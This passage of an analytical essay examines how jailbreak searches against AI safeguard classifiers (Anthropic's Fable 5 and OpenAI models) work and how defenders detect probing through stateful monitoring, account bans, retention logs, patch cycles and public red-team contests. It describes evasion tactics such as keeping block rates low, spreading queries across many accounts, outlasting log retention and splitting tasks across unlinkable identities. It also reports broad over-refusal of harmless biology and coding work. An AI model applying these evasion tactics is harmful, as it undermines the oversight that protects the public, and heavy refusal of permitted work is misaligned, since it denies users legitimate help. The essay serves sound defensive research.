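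Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, and this one could go back after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards. The comparison is useful because the attacker stayed the same while the safeguards changed. However, the attacker had at most 400 turns with the model per run, which is very few compared with 660,000 queries.

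*A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* supplies a larger automated test from outside the company. 

This June 2026 study made hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had three AI judges vote on each apparent success. The most successful attack on Opus 4.8 worked for 11.5% of the requests, and the most successful on Fable 5 worked for 6.1%, or nearly 480. Fable 5's classifiers don't cover all ten categories, so much of this probably measures the model's own trained refusals. The result suggests that these refusals are the weaker layer, which agrees with the institute's experience.

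In the September tests of Fable 5.1, the number of breaks depends on what counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidates. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten rested on answers its policy allows. Yet in four of those ten sessions the testers ended up with a working exploit, because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The testers therefore got some help even though every safeguard behaved as intended. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test that prediction.

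Gray Swan, a security company, also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information from the model on two of 200 questions, both on topics with legitimate and harmful uses. It produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios built around known software flaws.

There is no figure from the institute to compare with these. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, before release. The missing results make progress over time harder to follow. The institute has developed successful jailbreaks against every model it has tested, so its results at least show how long a very capable attacker needs. The September figures come from testers Anthropic hired, and Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests are about 1% of the number used in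 the February attack.

OpenAI's recent figures show a similar trend to Anthropic's and have similar limits. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The search evidently found some, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions improving the safeguards' coverage of them. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the attacks, and Astra could do worse against one designed for it, as the jump from 0% to 71% in the open pipeline illustrates.

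Public claims of success are even harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic answered that it wasn't a real one. Both accounts can be accurate if the safeguard has a wide safety margin, meaning it also blocks some harmless requests, because a hacker may then get past it without obtaining anything dangerous.

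My reading would be that the newer safeguards have made universal jailbreaks considerably harder to find by hand. 

It is much less certain how much harder defenders have made it to find jailbreaks automatically, because no published test has repeated the February attack at full scale on a 2026 model using ordinary accounts.

### Criminals

Very little of this evidence concerns people who meant harm. Even the Proofpoint case, which resembles a criminal attack, was an exercise by security researchers, and PromptRiskDB labels it as one.

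Criminals probably probe safeguards, but public cases are a poor guide to how often. Someone who finds a working jailbreak and wants to use it has good reason to keep quiet, because the company will try to fix any jailbreak it hears about. If they prepared the attack on another model, the company also won't have a record of their failed attempts. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which suggests that it takes large-scale probing seriously but doesn't show who is doing it.

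The research gives some idea of what a criminal would need. A few hundred dollars in fees would not deter a criminal business. Expertise is a bigger obstacle, because the institute's team spent months on the work and a professional needed weeks to repeat it. UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who have smaller query budgets and less time. Most criminals presumably fit that description, unlike a well-funded state.

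But only one person needs the expertise. A universal jailbreak works for anyone who has it, so a criminal who couldn't develop one might buy or copy it and use it until the company notices and fixes the gap. AI may also supply some of the expertise. The automated attacker that got Fable 5 to complete 5% of its hacking tasks was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards, and criminals can already download capable open models and remove their refusals.

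## Can defenders detect the probing itself?

When a jailbreak works, the classifier has labelled the request as harmless, so the company's records show an ordinary exchange. The search that led to the jailbreak is much easier to notice because it takes many queries, most of them similar, and the classifier blocks a large share of them.

An attacker who avoids blocks learns less from each query, because the answers are more predictable. If the classifier blocks half of the queries, each answer carries one bit of information, but if it blocks only 1%, each answer carries about 0.08 bits. At the 1% rate, the attacker needs about 12 times as many queries to learn the same amount, which makes the probing easier to detect by counting queries. Those queries trigger only a quarter as many blocks, so the probing is harder to detect by counting blocks.

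UK AISI recommends what it calls *batch-level monitoring*, which is watching many queries or accounts together instead of judging each exchange alone. It recommends this because its own attack is a general search procedure, which a company can't patch as it would a single trick, and because better classifiers may not be enough to stop it.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write the difference in symbols. An ordinary classifier computes its verdict $C(x_t)$ from the current query $x_t$ alone. A *stateful* classifier computes $C_s(x_t, S_{t-1})$, where $S_{t-1}$ is a record of what came before, and then updates the record:

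$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The record can range from a count of blocks for each account to the full text of a month's traffic.

### Counting blocks

In the institute's search, with 330,000 of its 660,000 queries blocked, a ban after 100 blocks would use up 3,300 accounts, and a ban after 10 would use up 33,000. If each new account costs the attacker a dollar, the stricter rule adds $33,000, which is 100 times the cost of the queries.

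A company would struggle to enforce a limit that strict on a model with a wide safety margin. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing firm Vals AI gave it at launch. At that rate, a biologist could have reached 10 blocks in about 10 questions. The company can see the classifier scores it hides from users, so it could instead count only blocks with very high scores. But an attacker working close to the decision boundary would then have few blocks counted.

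One advantage of counting blocks is that the company needn't store anyone's text. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for business customers whose prompts and answers it has agreed not to store.

Rate limits slow a search, but a limit that suits commercial customers is far too high to stop one. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, a single account could send 660,000 queries in about six hours. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years, but 30 accounts working together could finish in about three weeks.

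How well bans and rate limits work depends on how hard it is to open another account. A company can ask for a phone number or a credit card, but these reveal little about who is behind the account. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

### Looking for near-copies

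A company can also compare each new query with earlier ones. Researchers first developed this approach for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by repeatedly making small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained a neural network to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. For every new query, their detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages the distances to them. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the company closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

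Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against this defence, but it detected one 288 times in about 14,700 queries and the other 6,377 times in about 325,000. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is almost as often as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Attackers who disguised their queries were better at avoiding detection. The most effective disguised attack succeeded 76% of the time and used up 97 accounts for each altered picture.

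An attacker could avoid bans altogether by waiting for the company to delete old queries before sending more. If the company keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 detections would take more than a year. If it keeps them for 30 days, the attack would take about eight years. The count of 97 comes from tests on tiny images, so these estimates may not carry over to text. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing the lists of numbers would have cost Google at most $0.14 per user per month.

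The detector's main weakness was that it kept a separate record for each account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker has many accounts and can send millions of queries. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, which is mostly the same for near-copies, and compares it with the fingerprints of recent queries from all accounts. It refuses a matching query instead of banning the sender, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and caught more than 90% of the queries in them. Attackers who carried on after the first detection never succeeded.

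*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers who adapted to four such detectors, including Blacklight, raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Detectors for images have also been poor at separating attacks from ordinary use when the two are mixed. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 42% for earlier detectors on mixed traffic and 6% for a new one, which also uses changes in the classifier's scores over time. The new rate is much lower, but a company with millions of users still couldn't ban 6% of them.

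### Detectors for language

Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of probing in text than in images. An attacker can phrase the same request in many ways, and ordinary users, such as students with the same homework, often send nearly identical requests. A text detector therefore has to group related queries and then decide whether each group is harmful.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a detector that identifies probing in two steps. It sorts queries into clusters by meaning, and once a cluster has five queries, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether they look like an attack. If they do, the detector blocks every later query that falls into the cluster. The attacker then sees only blocks and can't tell whether a change has helped.

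The researchers tested the detector on 35 kinds of harmful request. The institute's attack succeeded on 77% of them against a classifier that judged each query alone, and on none once the researchers added the detector. Another automated attack's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. But attackers who adapted to the detector, knowing its general design but not its current records, had success rates of up to 100%.

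Even the good results come from favourable conditions. The researchers built their classifiers from general-purpose models, and their tests of the attacks' success included no ordinary traffic for the attacker to hide in. When they measured the effect on ordinary users separately, the detector blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. An attacker could deliberately raise that rate. By controlling 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, the researchers raised it by another 5.2 percentage points. If customer complaints force a company to switch the detector off, the company loses its protection just as it would if an attacker evaded it.

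*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced the detector that Sabolić and colleagues adapted. It is designed to catch hacking projects that an attacker has divided among several accounts so that each account's work looks harmless. An ordinary monitor caught such projects only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by AI agents. The new detector gives each conversation a suspicion score, groups related conversations from different accounts, and has a language model review a group once it contains enough moderately suspicious conversations. About 99% of traffic never needs this review and passes with almost no delay.

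The new monitor caught more attacks than the ordinary one, but both caught fewer when there was more harmless traffic. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false positives in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. A real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

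Brown and colleagues then had six people attack the monitor for two months. The attackers could see its scores and how it grouped their conversations, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. This is the most encouraging result for a company that wants to detect probing, since the monitor wasn't designed to detect it and the attackers knew how the monitor worked. But someone who works hard enough at disguising their queries can still get part of a task done.

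### Most flagged accounts are innocent

A monitor can be very accurate and still flag mostly the wrong people. As a second illustration, suppose that 1 in 100,000 accounts is probing, and that a monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. Among 10 million accounts there are 100 probers, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 innocent accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are really probing is

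$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. For half of the flagged accounts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Detectors for language are a long way from that. If a monitor caught 66% of probers and wrongly flagged 1.5% of everyone else, as in Brown and colleagues' test with more ordinary traffic, only about one flagged account in 2,200 would belong to a prober. The comparison is rough because they counted attacks and conversations instead of accounts, but the gap is too wide for this difference to matter much.

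Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. If it bans every flagged account, it bans about 100 innocent users for each prober. If it instead has someone spend ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, the reviews take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large AI company can easily afford that to find 99 people searching for a jailbreak.

A second automated check could shorten the list. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining innocent accounts, about 100 would stay on the list with the 99 probers. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first check flags a virologist because of the subject matter, the second probably will too.

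People who test safeguards for a living are even harder to separate from attackers, because they also send many related queries, have a lot of them blocked, and then try again. Evaluators with no interest in safeguards can produce a similar record. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, so an evaluator would reach 10 blocks after about 30 tasks. A company that bans people on this evidence will lose some of the researchers who might have reported a flaw.

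Companies can prevent some of these mistakes by arranging the testing beforehand, as they did when they exempted the institute's accounts from bans. This helps an established organisation more than an independent researcher who hasn't found anything yet. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an appeal for business customers whose text the company can't read. The customer chooses what to show the company.

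### How many accounts can an attacker get?

Attackers have already obtained accounts in numbers close to the 33,000 in the first illustration. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, to train their own models. If Anthropic had banned each account after 10 blocks, 24,000 accounts would have allowed 240,000 blocks, enough for nearly three quarters of the search in the illustration.

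So a ban after 10 blocks would probably stop a hobbyist and most criminals, but an organisation with the resources of a large AI company could come close to getting enough accounts, though it might be noticed. Anthropic did find these networks, even though the companies mostly wanted ordinary answers, which were unlikely to be blocked. A jailbreak search of the same size would trigger many more blocks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the detection took, and a network that Anthropic missed wouldn't appear in its figures.

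According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

In a hacking case, Anthropic also worked out what attackers were doing by combining evidence from separate sessions, but only afterwards. Brown and colleagues describe how the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against 30 targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks.

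Linking fails if the attacker's requests have nothing recognisable in common. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who split a harmful task into permitted requests, send them from accounts that the company can't connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. The researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, allowing each policy to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests that needed similar abilities and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy, even one that had information no real company would have, either failed to stop the attacks or refused too much. On kinds of task that the defence hadn't seen before, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

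Attackers can evade detection by spreading requests over several conversations, even without extra accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that could read all of a user's separate conversations, and attackers who split up their requests still often got past it.

These results are worse for defenders than the ones on probing, because someone who divides a task into permitted questions can ask about a different subject each time and may never trigger a block. Someone searching for a jailbreak, in contrast, has to compare one attempt with the next, which usually makes the attempts resemble each other.

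### What the logs cost

A company can compare queries only if it keeps some record of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company stores prompts and answers for 30 days because some attacks consist of hundreds of closely related requests, and some spying or extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can examine many exchanges together. The rule took effect with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It changed nothing for people using the consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it did affect businesses that had *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or answers.

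By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic logs each access in a record the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a deeplearning.ai article.

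Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will hold their documents, and storing the documents breaks that promise even if the AI company doesn't train on them. Thieves can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased.

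Anthropic introduced the rule for safety, but it also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. Other evaluators also held back their private questions.

In an August risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic wrote that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI promised later that month to keep offering zero retention. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, including repeated probing of safeguards, and reports to OpenAI only the type of activity it finds. The text stays on the customer's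 servers, or on OpenAI's under an encryption key that the customer controls.

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, and so see more of what they do, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is doing the probing time to stop.

Anthropic has since softened its own rule. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announces a system, designed with more than 100 businesses, that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention.

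This should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details or one of its employees is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, since the warning goes to the attacker. A search spread over several customers' accounts may also be harder to notice when each customer holds its own logs, and Anthropic had published few technical details when it announced the system. The risk is probably small as long as Anthropic offers the arrangement only to businesses it has checked, because an attacker can't set up established businesses as easily as accounts.

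## What do defenders learn from running safeguards in public?

Banning an account stops one attacker but leaves the gap they found open to others. To close it, the company has to change the safeguard, usually by retraining a classifier on examples of what went wrong.

### The patch cycle

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the classifier it sells to other businesses. An update starts when someone notices a failure. Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. A customer may also report a harmful subject that the classifier wasn't trained on. For example, a bank might see that requests for help with gambling are getting through.

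Software also searches the traffic for such subjects. It measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the training data and keeps the conversations that are unusually far away. Once 30 of these form a cluster, a person looks at them.

The next step is to check that the failure is real. Some public claims turn out to be wrong, or at least the company disputes them, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 jailbreak that SecurityWeek reported. At Sangfor, a person confirms the failure and writes a description of it with at least 30 examples.

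Thirty examples are too few to retrain a classifier well, so language models write about 4,000 more, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless half stops the classifier from treating a topic itself as harmful. If every training example about gambling were harmful, the classifier would learn to block the whole subject, including questions about how to quit.

Other programs then check the labels, pick out the examples that the current classifier gets wrong, retrain it and test the result. If the new version passes, it goes into service. If not, the system writes more examples or a person takes over. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did all of it. In two months, the system produced classifiers that passed the company's own tests for 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. These figures all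 come from the company.

One test should check for new false positives. A company can do this by running the new classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call *shadow deployment*. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to measure a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system. The system it replaced had a refusal rate of 0.38%. But a company learns very little about missed attacks from a shadow test, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic and nobody has labelled the ones the classifier misses.

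### How few examples it takes

A company may have seen a new kind of jailbreak only once. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to train a defense. They took one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained a classifier on the variations and harmless requests.

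The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions of each kind, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Most of the improvement came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variations.

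Retraining only slightly increased the number of harmless requests the classifier refused. The increase would probably be a little larger in real use, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same public collection as those in the training data. A real attacker would also try to beat the new classifier, which the researchers didn't do when they wrote their altered attacks. The method needs at least one example of a jailbreak, so it does nothing about jailbreaks the company never hears of.

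Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They put together 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, in the order they appeared. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most jailbreaks shared online resembled earlier ones. Retraining fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that label.

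Attackers can also exploit the retraining cycle. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers who get a few of their own examples into the training data can corrupt the retrained classifier, so that it blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through.

### Fable 5's hacking classifier, June 2026

Within three days of Fable 5's release on June 9, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report led to the export controls and the model's suspension.

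Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and many of them could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 normally blocked as part of its safety margin.

Anthropic patched the gap anyway by training a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extremely strong. The model became available again on July 1.

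The patch also caused more false positives in routine coding. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so it's hard to tell whether the patch was worth it. By Anthropic's account, the benefit was small, since an attacker could have got the same help from any of the eight weaker models. But its best public model was offline and the government was waiting, so Anthropic probably had more reason to show that it had closed the gap than to avoid some extra false positives.

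The next feedback came from those programmers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told users that some of them would see roughly 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session.

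### Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, although it knew that most people asking them meant no harm. It had said in its launch announcement that it would start with strict safeguards and reduce false positives later. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

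After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules for what to allow and block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then generated new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

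The new version, announced on August 7, cut biology fallbacks by 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and gives doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less from the update than students and patients did.

Starting broad makes sense because a company is more likely to hear about the harmless questions it blocks than the harmful answers it lets through. A user with a harmless question sees that the classifier has blocked it and may complain, while a user who gets a harmful answer has no reason to tell anyone. A company that starts broad mostly errs by blocking harmless questions, which it can discover and reverse. If it starts narrow, it may only learn of an error after someone has done damage.

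Besides annoying users, the strategy will drive away biologists who find the model useless, so the company will see fewer of the requests it needs to get the boundary right. The company may also narrow the classifier because it is losing customers, whether or not it has learned enough to do so safely.

### What an update tells an attacker

An attacker can send a classifier the same requests before and after an update and compare the answers to see where the two versions disagree.

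After the June update, the newly blocked requests showed roughly what Anthropic had patched. Software companies have a similar problem. As Anthropic points out, attackers can sometimes learn how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. But Anthropic runs Fable 5's classifiers on its own servers, so it can replace the old version for everyone. Knowing about the closed gap helps an attacker only if there are similar gaps in Fable 5's classifiers or in another company's product.

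The August update made each remaining block more informative. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 50 of which were worth blocking, and the new one blocks 150, including the same 50. The share of blocks that point to something dangerous would rise from 5% to 33%. Attackers could learn roughly what is still blocked without sending any queries, though, because Anthropic's announcement lists the fields.

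On its own, the higher threshold would make a trick that slightly lowers a request's score more likely to unlock something harmful. But Anthropic also retrained the classifier to tell harmless and risky biology apart more accurately, which should make such tricks less effective. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without tests of the same attacks on both versions.

### Inviting the public to attack

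Companies can also ask people to attack their safeguards. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which was guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

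The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched the gaps. The event therefore measured how long one fixed version of the classifiers would resist attack.

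Gray Swan runs larger competitions in which participants try to make AI agents break their rules, often by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. This is a different problem from a user asking for help with a weapon, but it shows how many successful attacks a public event can produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4%, and participants made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had asked for.

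The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a test for other models. Most agents broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts, including models that hadn't been in the competition. A test like this becomes less useful once developers train on it, so the organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and add new attacks from later competitions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept coming at about the same rate until the end, so the participants hadn't run out of attacks that worked. It's less clear how many separate weaknesses they had found, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates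 and many of the 8,648 successes may be reworkings of the same few ideas.

Each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, and the British and American government institutes received all of the attacks. Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Defenders can also use public attacks for controlled experiments. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In October and November 2024, they randomly varied the model, its task and the order of some of the defences for 15,448 players, who sent 279,675 prompts. When the researchers replayed players' final prompts against three of the defences, all three blocked the same attack only 14.5% of the time. Combining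 the defences caught more attacks because they missed different ones.

The researchers also tested a defence that closes a session after three flagged prompts. It would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all the defences judging each prompt alone, because the players' earlier attempts had been flagged. An attacker could get around it by opening a new session, unless the company links sessions or accounts.

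Closing sessions also affects ordinary users. To estimate how much, the researchers strung together unrelated harmless prompts into artificial sessions. But a real user tends to stay on one subject, so a chemist who triggers one flag is likely to trigger more. Closing sessions could therefore affect specialists more than the experiment suggests.

### What defenders don't see

A Gandalf player has to enter the password to reach the next level, so the researchers could record successful attacks automatically. An AI company learns of a successful attack only if someone reports it or a later check finds it. Ten known jailbreaks might be half of those in use, or 1%. If reports fall after a patch, the safeguard may have improved, or the people who find jailbreaks may have stopped reporting them.

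A slower check after the conversation can find some of the successful attacks that went unnoticed. Piet and colleagues built one that takes a suspicious prompt, replaces its question with known harmful ones, and sees whether the model answers them. It caught some new attacks that the weekly retraining had missed. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, or 10,000 in every million, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the classifier automatically.

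Sangfor's search of its traffic can also miss new attacks, because someone who sends only ten prompts of a new kind won't produce a cluster of 30. Ming and colleagues also consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so much, so they leave that job to the security team. The company therefore still depends on people to tell it about new jailbreaks, even though its patch cycle is highly automated.

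The company's data also omits attackers who practise on a freely downloadable model, like those in McKenzie and colleagues' stand-in experiment. Results from the 2025 Gray Swan competition are somewhat reassuring for defenders. Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks developed on weak models transferred less well. Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, was among the models most vulnerable to attacks developed on other models, so it may be a poor choice for preparing an attack on a stronger one.

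Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, another downloadable model, but failed on every closed model in the later competition. The organisers chose these attacks because they failed on the closed models, so they aren't evidence that such attacks rarely transfer.

A patch can also be too narrow. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that altered versions would succeed more often. After their patch, the original kinds of attack kept 0.4% of their earlier success rate, while altered versions kept 6.4%. Attackers can also rerun an automated search like the UK AI Security Institute's against the new classifier.

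Peng and colleagues point out that rapid patching works best when each failure does little damage. If an attacker needs weeks of help from a model, a patch on the second day cuts off most of that help. But a patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

### Could private testing have taught the same?

Anthropic could have learned much of this before release. In private tests of the older Constitutional Classifiers, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. After the company switched to judging each answer together with its question, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query.

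Participants in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak in a week. In an earlier private bounty, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding one. But the private testers faced a prototype that refused far more harmless requests, and they had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight. These differences could explain the result just as well as the larger number of participants in the public test.

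Who does the testing seems to matter more than whether it's public. Participants in another of Anthropic's bounties found no jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in full detail. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic ran two bounties before launching Fable 5, but within days Amazon's researchers found a gap that mattered to the government. Amazon was already a partner in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's models for defensive security work, so Anthropic could have asked it to test the safeguards before release. However, Anthropic might have dismissed the finding as minor if the government hadn't reacted.

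Experts could also have reviewed the biology rules in advance, though this would have delayed the launch. A company can also measure false positives without releasing a new model, by running the new classifier on an older model's traffic without acting on its results. This works less well when the new model can do things the old one couldn't, since people will ask it for different things.

Private testing can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data missed almost nothing at first, so testing it then would have revealed few flaws. Most of the jailbreaks it later missed appeared only after people had spent months using and attacking public chatbots.

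## When does keeping a defence secret help, in theory?

A company can't keep people from querying a public safeguard, but it can decide how much to tell them about how the safeguard works. Cryptographers and armies have faced the same decision for much longer, and cryptographers have mostly favoured disclosure while armies have mostly favoured secrecy.

### What is a classifier's key?

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as Hall, Mundahl and Park recount in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025). Only the *key*, a number that the users can change whenever they like, has to stay secret. Hall and colleagues also quote the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used". Security experts now use "security by obscurity" to criticise anyone who relies on hiding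 how a system works.

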